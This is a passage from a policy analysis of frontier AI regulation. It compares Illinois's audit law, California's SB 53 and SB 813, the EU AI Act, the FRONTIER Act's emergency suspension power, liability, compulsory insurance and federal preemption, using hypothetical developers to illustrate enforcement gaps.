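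A second argument is that large penalties would make developers' frameworks vaguer. If Pellworth faced a possible fine of $1.2 billion, its lawyers might replace "no release before safeguard tests are complete" with "we conduct testing as appropriate". The company would then be almost impossible to fine, and the public would know less about its testing.

The argument from publicity is weaker than it looks. Customers leave only if they hear about the violation, think it is serious and have somewhere better to go. There are only a few leading developers, and the others may have similar records. A settlement with no admission of wrongdoing may not trigger a contract clause or help an injured person much in court. The extra losses from publicity are probably real in a scandal, but they are least reliable for a quiet breach such as Ostrander's early release, the kind audits are best suited to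 finding.

The penalties are also small for repeat offenders. Pellworth could break its framework once a month for a year and owe Illinois at most $34 million, less than 0.1% of its revenue. An attorney general with a limited budget would have good reason to spend it elsewhere, because a case that occupied several lawyers and a technical expert for a year could easily cost the state more than the $1 million it might collect for a first violation.

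The same arithmetic applies to auditors. SB 1047 would have penalized auditors who intentionally or recklessly broke its audit rules, apparently by up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. An auditor who feared losing Ostrander's $2 million a year might well have risked those penalties.

A maximum penalty of $1 million seems too low for the largest developers, but raising it alone could make frameworks vaguer. It would be better to set minimum requirements for frameworks first, as the FRONTIER Act would, and then tie the maximum penalty to revenue. A developer could then no longer escape a large penalty by promising less than the minimum.

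### When someone is hurt

Damages change these sums greatly, but only after a breach has harmed somebody. Suppose criminals use Pellworth's untested model to shut down the computers of several hospitals, which lose $200 million. If the hospitals sued and won, compensatory damages alone would be 200 times the Illinois penalty.

Punitive damages could be much larger still. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards above a single-digit ratio to compensatory damages would be constitutional. At nine to one, the hospitals could receive up to $1.8 billion in punitive damages, and Pellworth would owe $2 billion in all, more than the maximum European fine.

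But Pellworth would decide whether to release the model before it knew any of this. If it put the chance of such an attack at 1% and the hospitals' chance of winning at 10%, its expected loss would be $2 million (0.01 × 0.1 × $2 billion), far below the $300 million it would gain by launching early. The 10% is a guess that allows for the difficulty of proving causation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm.

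A penalty for the breach itself avoids two of these difficulties, since the state does not have to wait for an attack or prove what caused it. Large damages matter most after a disaster, so the state still has to rely mainly on civil penalties before one.

### Harms that no company could pay for

The deterrence condition assumes that the company can pay *F*, but for the worst harms it can't. Suppose that a developer worth $20 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk each year of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected harm is $500 million a year. The owners can lose only their $20 billion, so their expected loss is $20 million a year.

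A safeguard that removed the risk for $50 million a year would be well worth the money for the public, but not for the company's owners. Raising the damages from $500 billion to $5 trillion would not change this, because the company would already be bankrupt. Lawyers call such a defendant "judgment-proof". Damages also cannot compensate victims who have died.

A company could make the problem worse by putting its riskiest model in a subsidiary with few assets. Illinois counts affiliates' revenue when deciding whether a developer is large, but its Act does not make those affiliates pay the subsidiary's penalty. An earlier Senate print of New York's bill would have made affiliates jointly liable if they had arranged their structure to avoid paying, much as SB 1047 would have. The amended penalty section contains no such rule.

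American law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed using punitive damages in smaller cases to make up for disasters that nobody could pay for. Suppose for every $500 billion disaster there are 1,000 smaller incidents with the same cause, each doing $10 million of damage. If each incident also carried $500 million in punitive damages, developers as a group would face the full cost of the disaster in advance, while they were still able to pay it.

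Weil's proposal would give companies a strong reason to take near misses seriously. But the punitive award in the example is 50 times the compensatory one, well beyond what the Supreme Court normally allows. US courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so applying the proposal to developers that were merely careless or unlucky would require a change in the law. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened.

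Compulsory insurance, which Weil also supports, would make developers pay for risk through a yearly premium. Suppose the $20 billion developer had to insure against another $50 billion of damage, only a tenth of the possible total. With a one-in-a-thousand risk, the premium would be at least $50 million a year. Adding the owners' own expected loss of $20 million would bring the cost of the risk to at least $70 million, so the $50 million safeguard would now be worth buying.

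The example works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has the safeguard. If the insurer charged every developer the same premium, buying the safeguard would not reduce the developer's insurance bill. Insurers would therefore need the test results and audit reports that the other tools produce, and they would have a financial reason to read them carefully. An insurer that might lose $50 billion would probably scrutinize them more closely than a state agency that receives a redacted copy.

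Nuclear power is a precedent for compulsory insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the operator of a large US reactor must carry about $500 million of insurance, and after a serious accident every operator would contribute to a shared pool of more than $15 billion. The Act also limits the industry's total liability, so victims would depend on Congress for any compensation above the limit. AI developers might ask for a similar limit in exchange for compulsory insurance, and they would then again not have to pay for all the harm from the worst accidents.

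Insurers would also have much less data for setting premiums than they have for car accidents, which number in the millions. No AI model has yet caused a $500 billion disaster. If the true risk were one in 100 and the insurer assumed one in 10,000, the premium would be 100 times too low. One faulty model could also harm thousands of customers on the same day, so an insurer could not rely on many good years to offset a few bad claims. Some insurers might refuse to sell the cover, and a law requiring it would then effectively ban frontier development. Starting with a modest compulsory amount, such as $1 billion, would reduce that danger but do less to make developers pay for the worst risks.

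## Comparing this approach with other ways of regulating frontier AI

Illinois relies on a yearly audit and an attorney general who can sue. Six questions help compare this approach with the alternatives: who checks the developer, whether they check before or after release, what standard they apply, who can stop a model, what penalties a developer faces for noncompliance, and how fast the rules can change.

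Under the Illinois Act, the developer picks the auditor, who mostly reviews the past year and applies the developer's own framework. The Act gives no one the power to stop a model, and the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million. Changing the Act requires legislation, though a developer can revise its framework at any time.

Two of Ostrander's failures help compare the approaches. Ostrander broke a sensible rule by releasing a model a day before the safeguard test results arrived. In another version of the story, it fully complied with a weak rule by testing a safeguard only ten times. Illinois would probably catch the early release about a year after it happened and miss the weak test.

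### Disclosure without an audit

California's SB 53 requires companies to publish a framework, report on each new model and report serious incidents, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It doesn't require an outsider to compare the framework with what the company did, so Ostrander's early release would come to light only if somebody who knew the dates spoke up.

The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which called for policy that would "trust but verify". Governor Newsom commissioned the report after vetoing SB 1047. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, explains the reasoning. Legislators who act too early may lock in bad rules, and those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies publish evidence that later laws can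 use.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a good argument against a statute that fixes the number of safeguard tests, but a much weaker one against an audit like the one in Illinois, where the auditor applies whatever framework the company had at the time. If Ostrander adopted a better test in June, the auditor would check that test from June onwards.

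*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argues that disclosure needs outside verification. It quotes the California report's warning that transparency alone is not enough, since tobacco companies distorted public understanding of the evidence against them. It predicts that without verification, officials will enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. That seems likely, because an attorney general who has only the company's documents can notice a missing framework or an obvious contradiction, but not a wrong date.

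Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers do not consider SB 53 sufficient either. They want California to build up outside evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face attack, one of the most informative events of the year, may not have met SB 53's definition of a reportable incident, so a law designed to collect evidence could have missed it.

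SB 53 has the advantage of being cheap and narrow. According to the libertarian Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the law's value will depend on how well the state carries it out and whether the state keeps the definition of "frontier" up to date.

### A regulator that can test models itself

In the European Union, a public body does the checking. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models have had to assess and reduce those risks since August 2025, but they have until August 2027 for models already on the market.

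Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can:

1. demand documents and information from the developer
2. test the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough or it suspects a systemic risk
3. require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model
4. fine the developer.

As written, European law handles both test cases better than Illinois law. The Commission could have asked Ostrander for its test dates the morning after the release, and Ostrander could not have redacted them as a trade secret. The Commission could also have objected to the ten-attempt test, because the EU AI Act requires developers to reduce risk as well as keep their own promises.

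*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that the European rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any US state law. They extend to large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. However, a small team of engineers who must also consider manipulation has less time to spend on the risk of biological weapons. CSIS also notes that the EU AI Act does not require third-party evaluations, so oversight depends heavily on the Commission's own staff and the experts it hires.

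The enforcement powers are four months old, and nobody knows yet how firmly the Commission will use them. It would need to pay enough to attract people developers also want to hire. It may also face pressure from governments that want the latest models available in Europe. Most American states elect their attorneys general, who may be more willing than the Commission to take on a large company but usually have fewer engineers.

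Europe can change some of its rules faster than others. A voluntary code of practice spells out what developers should do, and its drafters can revise it without changing the AI Act. The Commission can also raise or lower the computing threshold, unlike the Commerce Department under the FRONTIER Act.

### Approval before release

American drug law is the usual precedent for requiring approval. In 1937 a company sold a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide without testing its safety. The medicine contained a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The law did not require safety tests, so officials could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. The next year, Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, and in 1962 it also required them to show that the drug worked.

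The current situation with AI is a little like the one in 1937, because California's attorney general is using older laws against OpenAI rather than the new AI statute.

Requiring approval before release would have prevented both of Ostrander's failures. The company could not have released a model before its tests were finished, and a competent reviewer would have rejected a test with ten attempts. This approach also sensibly puts the burden of proof on the developer, which must produce convincing evidence before it can earn anything from the model.

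The Trump administration briefly considered something similar. After Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, CSIS reports that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, talked about releasing future models only "after they've been proven safe". The executive order that followed in June made government access before release voluntary. The Gottheimer-Lawler bill would require a government review.

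The number of reviews would depend mostly on what counts as a new model. If ten developers each released four models a year, and each review took 30 days, three or four reviews would be under way at any time. If each developer also needed reviews for 40 changes a year to filters and settings, more than 35 would be under way at once. A small agency could plausibly handle the first workload but not the second. Yet a law that exempted every later change would let a company win approval for a version with strict safeguards and loosen them the following week.

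Drug reviewers also have better evidence than AI reviewers would. A pill stays the same after its trial, and the trial measures what happens to patients who take it. METR did not trust any of its own estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities, so an official who had to approve or reject Sol from those estimates would mostly have been guessing.

Approval before release can also come too late, as it would have for the Hugging Face attack. A licensing system that also covered training and internal use would be much more intrusive than drug approval. For now, compulsory approval seems easiest to justify for a few dangers that evaluators can test reasonably well, such as help with biological weapons, and hardest to justify for general ability.

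### Licensed verifiers with an emergency brake

The FRONTIER Act would put licensed private assessors (IVOs) between the developer and the government. Their adequacy assessments would catch the ten-attempt test at Pellworth, which is big enough to need an IVO, but not at Ostrander, which is too small.

Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentator's newsletter, warns that a shortage of assessors could have the same effect as a ban. Its example is a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months. The comparison fits approval systems better than this bill, because a very large developer would not need a favorable assessment before each release, so a slow IVO would delay the report but not the model. The newsletter also acknowledges that the bill spares small companies and calls for yearly reports on the supply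 of assessors.

What would set the bill apart from every state law is the power to stop a model. The U.S. House of Representatives text would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The process would work as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination. She gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close for that.
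2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue, the Secretary has to issue a final order with written findings, which lasts 90 days.
4. She can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, but needs a new finding based on current facts.

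The order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless it exempted them, later models trained largely on the model's outputs. This would stop a company from copying the suspended model's abilities into a new one. Congress would receive each order within three days.

Suspension could cost far more than a penalty. If the model brought in a quarter of Pellworth's $40 billion in yearly revenue, 45 days without it would cost about $1.2 billion, roughly the same as the maximum European fine. The threat of that loss would give Pellworth a strong reason to fix problems early, but a mistaken suspension order would be very expensive.

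The safeguards against mistakes are fairly weak. The Secretary would have to prove her case at the hearing, but she or an officer she had chosen would preside over it. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final order had replaced it. After that, a federal court in Washington could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. This may be acceptable in an emergency where a week's delay could be disastrous. Even then, having a judge review the order within, for example, two weeks would make the power safer without weakening it much.

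The bill would also restrain the government. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the emergency process as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill expressly applies this limit to the President. On 12 June, according to CSIS, the government used an export control directive to block people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The bill might not prevent a similar directive, since an administration could say it was protecting a national advantage rather than responding to an imminent catastrophe.

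Stopping a model also requires the technical means to do it. SB 1047 included a duty to build a shutdown capability, but CSIS found that such duties lost support and were missing from later state laws. In July, soon after the period the study covers, members of Congress revived the idea by introducing an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require certain developers to be able to shut down their systems (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*).

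The FRONTIER Act has a gap on whistleblower reporting, where Illinois is relatively strong. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. An employee would be the best early source on Ostrander's release, so this omission could matter more than some of the bill's elaborate reporting deadlines.

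### Leaving it to the courts

A state could also rely on liability lawsuits after someone is hurt, instead of special rules. Judges can apply the duty of reasonable care to dangers that no legislator foresaw, to small models as well as large ones, and to harms well below 50 injuries or $1 billion. The state also doesn't need to find auditors or define a frontier model.

But nobody would check Ostrander before an accident, and if no accident followed, nobody would learn of the early release or the weak test. Courts also develop the law slowly. A dispute over a model released in 2028 might produce a final ruling in 2033, after the company had replaced the model several times. This delay, the difficulty of proving causation and the limits on what a company can pay make liability more suitable as a supplement to this approach than as a substitute for it.

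California's SB 813 tries to connect private checking with later lawsuits. A company can choose to have an IVO verify its model, and the legal benefit shrank considerably as the bill developed. Take a hospital that sues Pellworth after an attack:

- **Immunity.** Under the March 2025 version, certification by a private body would have given Pellworth civil immunity, as California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes. The hospital would have lost even if it could prove carelessness.
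- **A presumption of reasonable care.** Another early version, summarized by Plural Policy, would have had the court presume that Pellworth was careful unless the hospital showed otherwise. This sounds generous, but someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway.
- **Evidence.** Under the law that the governor signed, a court may consider the audit. The hospital can argue that the audit was superficial or that Pellworth ignored it.

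The mildest version seems the best of the three. Immunity would have made a certificate so valuable that developers would have looked for the most lenient certifier. But a report used as evidence can help either side, so a company that expects a critical one has a reason not to request it. Ostrander would probably skip the review in the year when an outside check would be most useful. Under a voluntary system, the public therefore learns most about the companies that least need checking.

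### Promises without a law

Voluntary promises, such as those in the White House accord of September 2026, are the quickest to make and to change. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to CSIS. These tests can involve classified weapons knowledge that a private auditor might never see.

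The accord is not legally binding, so a company that ignored it would mainly risk bad publicity, though a broken promise could occasionally have legal consequences. An attorney general might sue Ostrander for deception if it kept telling customers that outsiders tested its models after that testing had stopped, but would have no case if Ostrander openly withdrew from the accord. OpenAI's embedded assessments have a milder version of the same weakness, since the company could decide for itself how much access would satisfy Altman's pledge.

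Voluntary commitments can still lead to laws. Twenty companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024, and California now requires the safety frameworks they promised to publish. CSIS finds that the bills that became law were mostly modest and matched existing industry practice, while more demanding bills failed. This finding is useful to legislators who need votes, but it offers little evidence of whether the modest laws work. Companies may also be careful about what they volunteer if they know it could become law.

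### Why OpenAI and Anthropic accepted an audit

The Illinois Act, which requires audits, passed with broad support from both parties, and Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic approved of it. Compulsory audits had earlier seemed to have little chance of passing. According to CSIS, legislators dropped them from California's bill and, after fierce opposition, from New York's.

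Part of the explanation may be that Illinois asked for much less than SB 1047. That bill combined audits with shutdown mechanisms and liability for catastrophic harm, according to Lawfare, and would also have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk, according to the California State Assembly. An audit against a company's own framework is easier to accept. Both companies already use outside evaluators, and a law would make competitors bear a similar cost.

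One criticism of the Illinois audit requirement is that companies accepted it because it leaves them in control of the standard. This is more convincing than the suspicion that the leading companies want to burden their rivals, because the revenue threshold means that only companies that can easily afford an audit have to hire an auditor.

Regulators can use rules or principles. A rule might require developers to make 1,000 attempts to defeat a safeguard before release, while a principle might require them to take reasonable care against misuse. The rule is much easier to enforce because an investigator can count attempts. It also makes a new company's obligations clear and treats every developer alike. But a developer could comply by repeating the same easy attack 1,000 times, and the number might make no sense for next year's models. The principle would cover both problems, though it might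 take years for a jury to decide what it required.

Illinois avoids the choice by letting each company write its own rules. This keeps the rules current and gives the auditor something definite to check, but it also lets the ten-attempt test pass. It would be better to use firm rules for procedure, where the technology matters little. A statute can safely require a written test plan, recorded dates, and results before release. A body that can revise its answer every few months should decide how many attempts are enough. The FRONTIER Act would give that job to the Commerce Department and require it to review the minimum requirements for frameworks at least once a year.

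### What could displace the state laws

The Illinois audit requirement takes effect in 2028, but federal action could block it before then. Only Congress, or an agency acting under powers from Congress, can override a valid state law. A president cannot do so by executive order, but can make it expensive for a state to keep the law.

Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from certain federal broadband funds. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly overrides conflicting state rules such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to override state laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group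 EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). The group is probably right that a policy statement cannot override a state law by itself, though a court might find the statement's reasoning persuasive.

Pressure can change or stop state AI legislation without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May, before any court had decided the lawsuits brought by xAI and the Justice Department. The White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to a Utah frontier AI bill by state Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, and the bill died in the state senate. Fiefia later beat a sitting senator in a primary by more than two to one, so voters don't seem to have minded his position (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

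The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast reports. The discussion draft of June 2026 proposed preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would have reached well beyond safety laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) lists among its targets a California law on disclosing training data and parts of another on marking AI-generated content.

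At a debate on 1 December, Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His objection applies even more strongly to the FRONTIER Act as introduced, because its preemption clause has no end date.

That clause is narrower in subject, however, since it is limited to disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate how people use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. The likely effects on the laws in this chain are uneven:

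| State law | Probable effect of the preemption clause as introduced |
|---|---|
| Illinois audit requirement | Displaced, unless a court decides that "new" spares existing laws |
| California and Illinois incident reporting | Displaced, with the same doubt |
| Illinois penalty for breaking one's own framework | Unclear, because following a framework is not the same as disclosing it |
| California register of AI auditors | Mostly survives, because its duties fall on auditors and not developers |
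| Unfair competition and public nuisance law | Survives as general law |

California's case against OpenAI could therefore continue under the bill.

Industry's main argument for preemption is consistency. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said at the December debate that the real question is whether the country has a harmonized approach. He cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they need to do so. Such conflicts are a real problem for the companies that face them, especially small businesses.

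The argument that state laws create a patchwork is weaker for frontier safety. California, New York and Illinois use almost the same definitions and thresholds, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a de facto national standard. The laws differ mainly in their audit requirements, whistleblower rules and the agencies that receive reports. A company with more than $500 million in revenue can presumably handle these differences. Illinois has also prevented further variation within the state by barring its cities from regulating AI.

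Trahan's revised version would make federal law only a floor. Alan Butler, the director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued at the same debate that Congress should match the strongest state protections, which would leave companies little reason to complain about differences. With a floor, it can be hard to determine which law is more protective. The Illinois ban on misleading statements is stricter than the federal one, but the state's definition of a reportable incident is narrower. Courts comparing whole statutes would have to weigh these differences against each other. Comparing one duty at a time would be easier, and Congress should specify that method in the text.

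The election has improved the prospects for a federal floor. Democrats will hold about 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. They will still be short of the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, and far short of the two-thirds majority in both chambers required to override a veto.

### How Illinois would accept a federal standard

Section 17 of the Illinois Act gives developers a way to avoid doing the same work twice. The state emergency management agency, consulting the attorney general, can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that meets four conditions in the Illinois General Assembly text:

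- Its incident reporting rules are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter.
- It doesn't have to send those reports to Illinois.
- It aims to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Act.
- It requires independent audits of both risk assessment and incident reporting, on terms substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter.

Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California and New York have similar provisions but without the audit condition. A developer that wants to use the federal route declares this to the agency, and after that any failure to meet the federal standard violates the Illinois Act. Federal guidance that is voluntary elsewhere could therefore become binding on a company that chose it.

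No suitable federal standard exists yet. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that companies must follow Illinois's rules until the federal government adopts comparable requirements, even if federal officials consider binding rules premature.

The FRONTIER Act might not qualify either. Its incident reporting is at least as strict, but its compliance audit checks only whether a developer followed its own framework. The framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to incidents, so the agency could accept an audit of it as sufficient. A stricter reading would require the auditor to check the incident reports themselves. Congress could settle this by adding incident reporting to the federal audit, which would also close a gap in the bill.

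Section 17 would be most useful if federal law set a minimum standard that states could exceed, because the Illinois audit would still be in force and a developer could satisfy both governments with one report. Under the July version of the bill, Illinois might have no audit requirement left to waive.

### The approaches side by side

| Approach | Who checks, and when | Standard | Who can stop a model | Cost of failure | How the rules change |
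|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and attorney general (Illinois) | An auditor the developer picks, yearly | Mainly the developer's own framework | Nobody under the Act | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | The company revises its framework; the legislature amends the Act |
| Disclosure alone (California SB 53) | Officials and the public, from what the developer publishes | The developer's own framework | Nobody under the law | Up to $1 million per violation | As in Illinois |
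| Regulator (EU) | The European Commission, at any time once the model is on the market | Duties in the AI Act, with a code of practice | The Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Quickly for the code, slowly for the Act |
| Approval (medicines) | A government agency, before sale | Evidence of safety and effectiveness | The agency | No sales | New guidance, within the statute |
| Licensed verifiers (FRONTIER Act) | An IVO for very large developers, at least every six months | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million a day for defying an order | Regulations, with a yearly review of framework rules |
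| Voluntary verification (California SB 813) | An IVO, if the company wants one | State law or a higher safety standard | Nobody under the law | A weaker position in court | The state agency revises its criteria |
| Liability alone | A judge or jury, after harm | Reasonable care | A court, by injunction | Damages, up to what the company can pay | Case by case, over years |
| Voluntary promises (White House accord) | Evaluators the company invites | What the company promised | The company | Mainly bad publicity | Whenever the company chooses |
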